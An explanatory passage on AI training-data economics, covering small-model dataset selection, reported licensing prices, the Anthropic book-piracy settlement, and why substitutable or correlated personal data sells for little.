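Small training runs can guide the choice between whole datasets. In *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained models of many sizes on 25 corpora. Ranking the corpora by the performance of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time.

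Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that changing the learning rate can reverse such a comparison. They recommend training the small models at a very low rate. With a rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models of 1 billion parameters. Neither study tested larger models.

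Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that a buyer can't judge data without inspecting it, but that inspection makes copying possible. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample with small models in a controlled setting and extrapolating from the results.

### What buyers pay

Most prices for data are secret. Jia and colleagues collected 73 public data deals, and the price was undisclosed in 57 of them. The other 16 totaled at least $677.3 million. The table combines Reddit's total from that study with prices from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who updated their paper in August 2026.

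| Data | Price | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp articles, for OpenAI | Over $250 million across five years, partly as credit for OpenAI's services | 2024 | Reported |
| Reddit posts, for Google | $60 million a year | 2024 | Reported |
| All of Reddit's data licences | $203 million | Early 2024 | Disclosed by Reddit |
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author | 2024 | Reported |
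| Expert-written data from Mercor | $450 million in annualised revenue, across all buyers | 2025 | Reported |

The News Corp deal is a poor benchmark for other publishers. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the publisher Man of Many, calls the deal an exception.

Developers could not license a whole pretraining corpus at $5,000 a book. At that price, the Harvard library's public-domain volumes would cost $4.9 billion and provide a small fraction of the text in a pretraining set. Such prices make more sense for small amounts of text that a developer cannot find elsewhere.

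Mercor connects AI developers with specialists who write new examples. The price is usually an hourly rate plus the platform's markup. Training tasks for reinforcement learning, which combine a problem with an automatic checker, have no comparable public price, but a buyer can estimate one from the labour. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs three hours for a task, and the platform adds 30%, the task costs $390. If half of the tasks are ones the model always solves or never solves, it learns almost nothing from them, and each useful task costs $780. That figure will rise as the model improves and solves more of the tasks every time.

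Publishers' AI licensing deals in 2026 have moved away from training, according to Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals (The Media Copilot, 2026, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*). In November, Yahoo became the first company to take a collective licence for text used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*). The same month, Condé Nast signed a multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). A publisher probably has more bargaining power over search than over training, because it can withhold new articles from a search tool but can't undo training that has already happened.

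### What data costs when a developer takes it without permission

In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them by the time a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to AP (2026). The settlement comes to about $3,100 a book before any deductions.

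William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of pirated copies. The cost therefore came from how the company obtained the books. Other courts do not have to follow this ruling, so a developer who buys every copy still faces some legal risk.

Anthropic's settlement cost less per book than HarperCollins' licence, but pirating the books risked a much larger bill. The US Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for the books in the settlement. Even a 2% chance of the maximum award would be an expected loss of $1.4 billion, close to what Anthropic paid.

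Some disputes end in a licence. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI through a commercial deal (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). In November 2026, Anthropic made its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press. Ehsan (2026) writes in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that the company had relied for years on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence.

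A developer can also infringe copyright by accident. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. A buyer should therefore ask suppliers to show where the data came from and to promise in the contract to cover any claims. A small supplier's promise reduces the expected loss very little, because the supplier may be unable to pay.

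### Why similar data fetches little

Two owners of identical datasets can be paid less than their Shapley values. If a buyer needs only one of the datasets, each owner has a reason to undercut the other until the price barely covers the cost of supplying the data. If the owners sold together, they could ask for up to the full value of 10.

Personal data poses a further problem because one person's data also reveals something about similar people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this lowers the price of such data, because people have less reason to protect their own data once other people's data has revealed much of what a platform wants to know about them.

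Suppose Ann and Ben have similar tastes, with a correlation of 0.9. Each would want $10 as compensation for a platform learning their tastes completely, and proportionally less for learning part. The platform first buys Ben's data for $10. Because their tastes are correlated, it also learns 81% (0.9²) of what there is to know about Ann's, and she gets nothing for that. Her own data now reveals only the remaining 19%, so she will sell it for $1.90.

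The platform has paid $11.90 for information that costs Ann and Ben $20 in lost privacy. If the information is worth $16 to the platform, the purchase is profitable but does more harm than good overall. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that closing such a market leaves people better off under some conditions. Competition between platforms does not fix the low prices and can make matters worse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that manages what people share.

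The privacy part of this argument doesn't apply to a published article or a licensed photograph, but close substitutes weaken those sellers' bargaining position too. An owner of unusual records, such as scans of a rare disease, can ask for more because other people's data doesn't replace them. Owners of ordinary material do better by selling as a group, but only if the group controls most of the close substitutes. If half the owners stay outside and sell cheaply, the buyer can buy from them instead.

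At present, intermediaries usually sell the data and keep the money. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the people who created the data. Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde used their union's bargaining power to get 25% of the revenue.
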